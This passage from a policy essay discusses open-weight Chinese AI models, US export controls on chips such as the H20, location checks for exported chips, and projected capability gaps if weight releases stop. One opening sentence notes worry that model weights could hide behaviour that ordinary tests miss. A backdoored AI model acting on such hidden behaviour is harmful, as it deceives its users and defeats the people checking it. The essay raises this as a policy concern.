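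The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. DoorDash has no contract with a Chinese developer and runs copies that no Chinese company can switch off. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models, according to the report. If it did, DoorDash would keep the models it has and lose only later ones. Hidden behaviour in the weights is a better reason for concern, and the chairmen warn that ordinary tests may not detect it.

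The more immediate threat to these users comes from Washington. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) covers the report, which recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure while building up American open models. According to TechCentral.ie, US federal agencies had already lost permission to use DeepSeek by 21 October. The report doesn't change the law, but a rule like the one it recommends would show how a government can restrict people who hold their own weights. Companies that wanted federal contracts would delete the files themselves, so officials wouldn't need to find them.

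Zuckerberg opposes restricting foreign open models and would rather remove hurdles for American ones. Brookings compares a ban on Chinese weights to the high US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less choice in the US while Chinese carmakers won customers elsewhere. A ban might similarly leave a city in Ohio having to use Ergo while a city in Brazil could still use Kimi K3.1 Pro.

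### How chip controls reach people who only run models

American chip rules affect which Chinese models a person in Lisbon can download next, even if that person runs them on a desktop computer and never buys a controlled chip. Chinese developers have trained models on Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, without importing the chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

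Without those chips, a developer can run fewer experiments at once, so it takes longer to work out what to train, and the final training run takes longer too. The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its overseas chips.

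Suppose each new Moonshot model is 64 days behind the frontier on the day its weights come out, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was. With a release every six months, someone who relies on Moonshot is 155 days behind on average. With a release every year, the average is 247 days, and the lag reaches 429 days just before each release. These figures may be too optimistic, because a developer with fewer chips would probably release models that are further behind. Other developers' releases would reduce the lag somewhat, but the same rule affects all Chinese developers.

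Amodei wants this effect, since he thinks chip controls hamper the training of dangerous models that American law can't reach. But the controls would also hamper the training of harmless models, such as one that a school in Lisbon might use. A developer that lacks the chips to serve many customers can still spread its model by letting other people run it on their own chips. The controls may therefore slow the creation of new models while giving Chinese developers a stronger reason to publish the ones they finish.

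### The dispute over the H20

An earlier argument about Nvidia's H20 was about whether chips for running models should face the same controls as chips for training them. The US rules of October 2023 restricted chips mainly by their arithmetic speed, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with those rules so that it could be sold in China. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, less than a sixth of the H100's 1,979 trillion, but it reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100.

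The H20 is better than the H100 for answering a single user, because memory speed limits how fast a model can do this. A model with 14 gigabytes of weights could produce up to about 285 tokens a second on an H20 and 240 on an H100. A training run limited by arithmetic would take more than six times as long on the H20. The H20 was a weak chip by the measure in the rules, even though it was very good for running models.

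In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 chip and for other chips that match its memory or interconnect bandwidth. Supporters of the restriction argued that reasoning models had made the capacity to run models strategically important, and that reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. The government reversed the policy in July. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, a word that the House committee later used about Chinese models. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

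The April restriction matters to private owners because it controlled memory bandwidth, which they need most. Home computers are still well below the restricted level. The Apple machines that run Muse Spark Open each read 1,200 gigabytes a second, under a third of the H20's speed. But home hardware improves every year, and a fixed limit on bandwidth would eventually cover it unless officials raised the limit or exempted consumer products.

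### Finding or disabling chips after sale

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained functions for tracking it or shutting it down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips have any such functions. The regulator was concerned partly because members of the US Congress had proposed making exported chips report their location, so that officials could detect smuggling.

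A location check can work by timing. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns it with a digital signature that no other chip can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that should be in Singapore but is in Beijing couldn't reply to a server in Singapore fast enough. The check can only narrow the chip's location to a region, and it can't turn the chip off.

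Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require location checks on advanced chips before export. The act wouldn't add them to a server a city bought last year, and its main requirement doesn't include an off switch. On 3 December 2026 Congress was still considering stricter chip controls for its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). It isn't clear whether the final bill will include location checks.

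A remote off switch would be far more serious for owners than a limit on new sales. To shut down a machine at present, a government has to find it and send someone there. If every data-centre chip had an off switch, the government could stop a foreign city's server as easily as it stopped Claude Fable 5.

### One or two years without new weights

The rates of progress on Epoch AI's capabilities index can be used to estimate what would happen if every developer stopped publishing model weights on the same day. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored 157.3 on the index and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, so the owner of an open-weight model would start about 5 points behind.

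| Pace of the frontier | Gap at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year, as before reasoning models | 5 | 11 | 17 |
| 14 points a year, as since September 2024 | 5 | 19 | 33 |
| 28 points a year, if progress doubled again | 5 | 33 | 61 |

At the current pace, an owner would be as far behind after 12 months as someone still using OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, when Fable 5 came out in June 2026. After 24 months, the owner would be as far behind as someone still using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, when Fable 5 came out.

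The gap in the length of tasks that models can complete also grows. In the earlier example, the best closed model could do 12-hour tasks and the best open one 7-hour tasks. At the same doubling rate, the best closed model would reach 54 hours after a year and almost 250 after two, while the open model stayed at 7.

Longer thinking couldn't make up for this. By Ord's rule and the growth rates used earlier, an owner who is 19 points behind, or about 16 months, needs roughly 60 to 740 times more compute per task to match the frontier. An owner 33 points behind needs 1,100 to 95,000 times more, which is past the range where the rule is likely to hold.

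Open-weight releases are unlikely to stop completely, because Amazon, Moonshot and Meta publish for different reasons. It is more likely that Beijing stops the release of Chinese weights, or that American users are no longer allowed to run them. In early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the frontier and Ergo was almost six. Losing the Chinese models would therefore set an owner back by about three months at first, or 3 points on Epoch AI's index. The loss could grow later, because Amazon would have less competition and less reason to publish its best work. Amazon told Axios that it saw a gap for a capable open-weight model from a trusted American company, in a market where many of the leading ones are Chinese.
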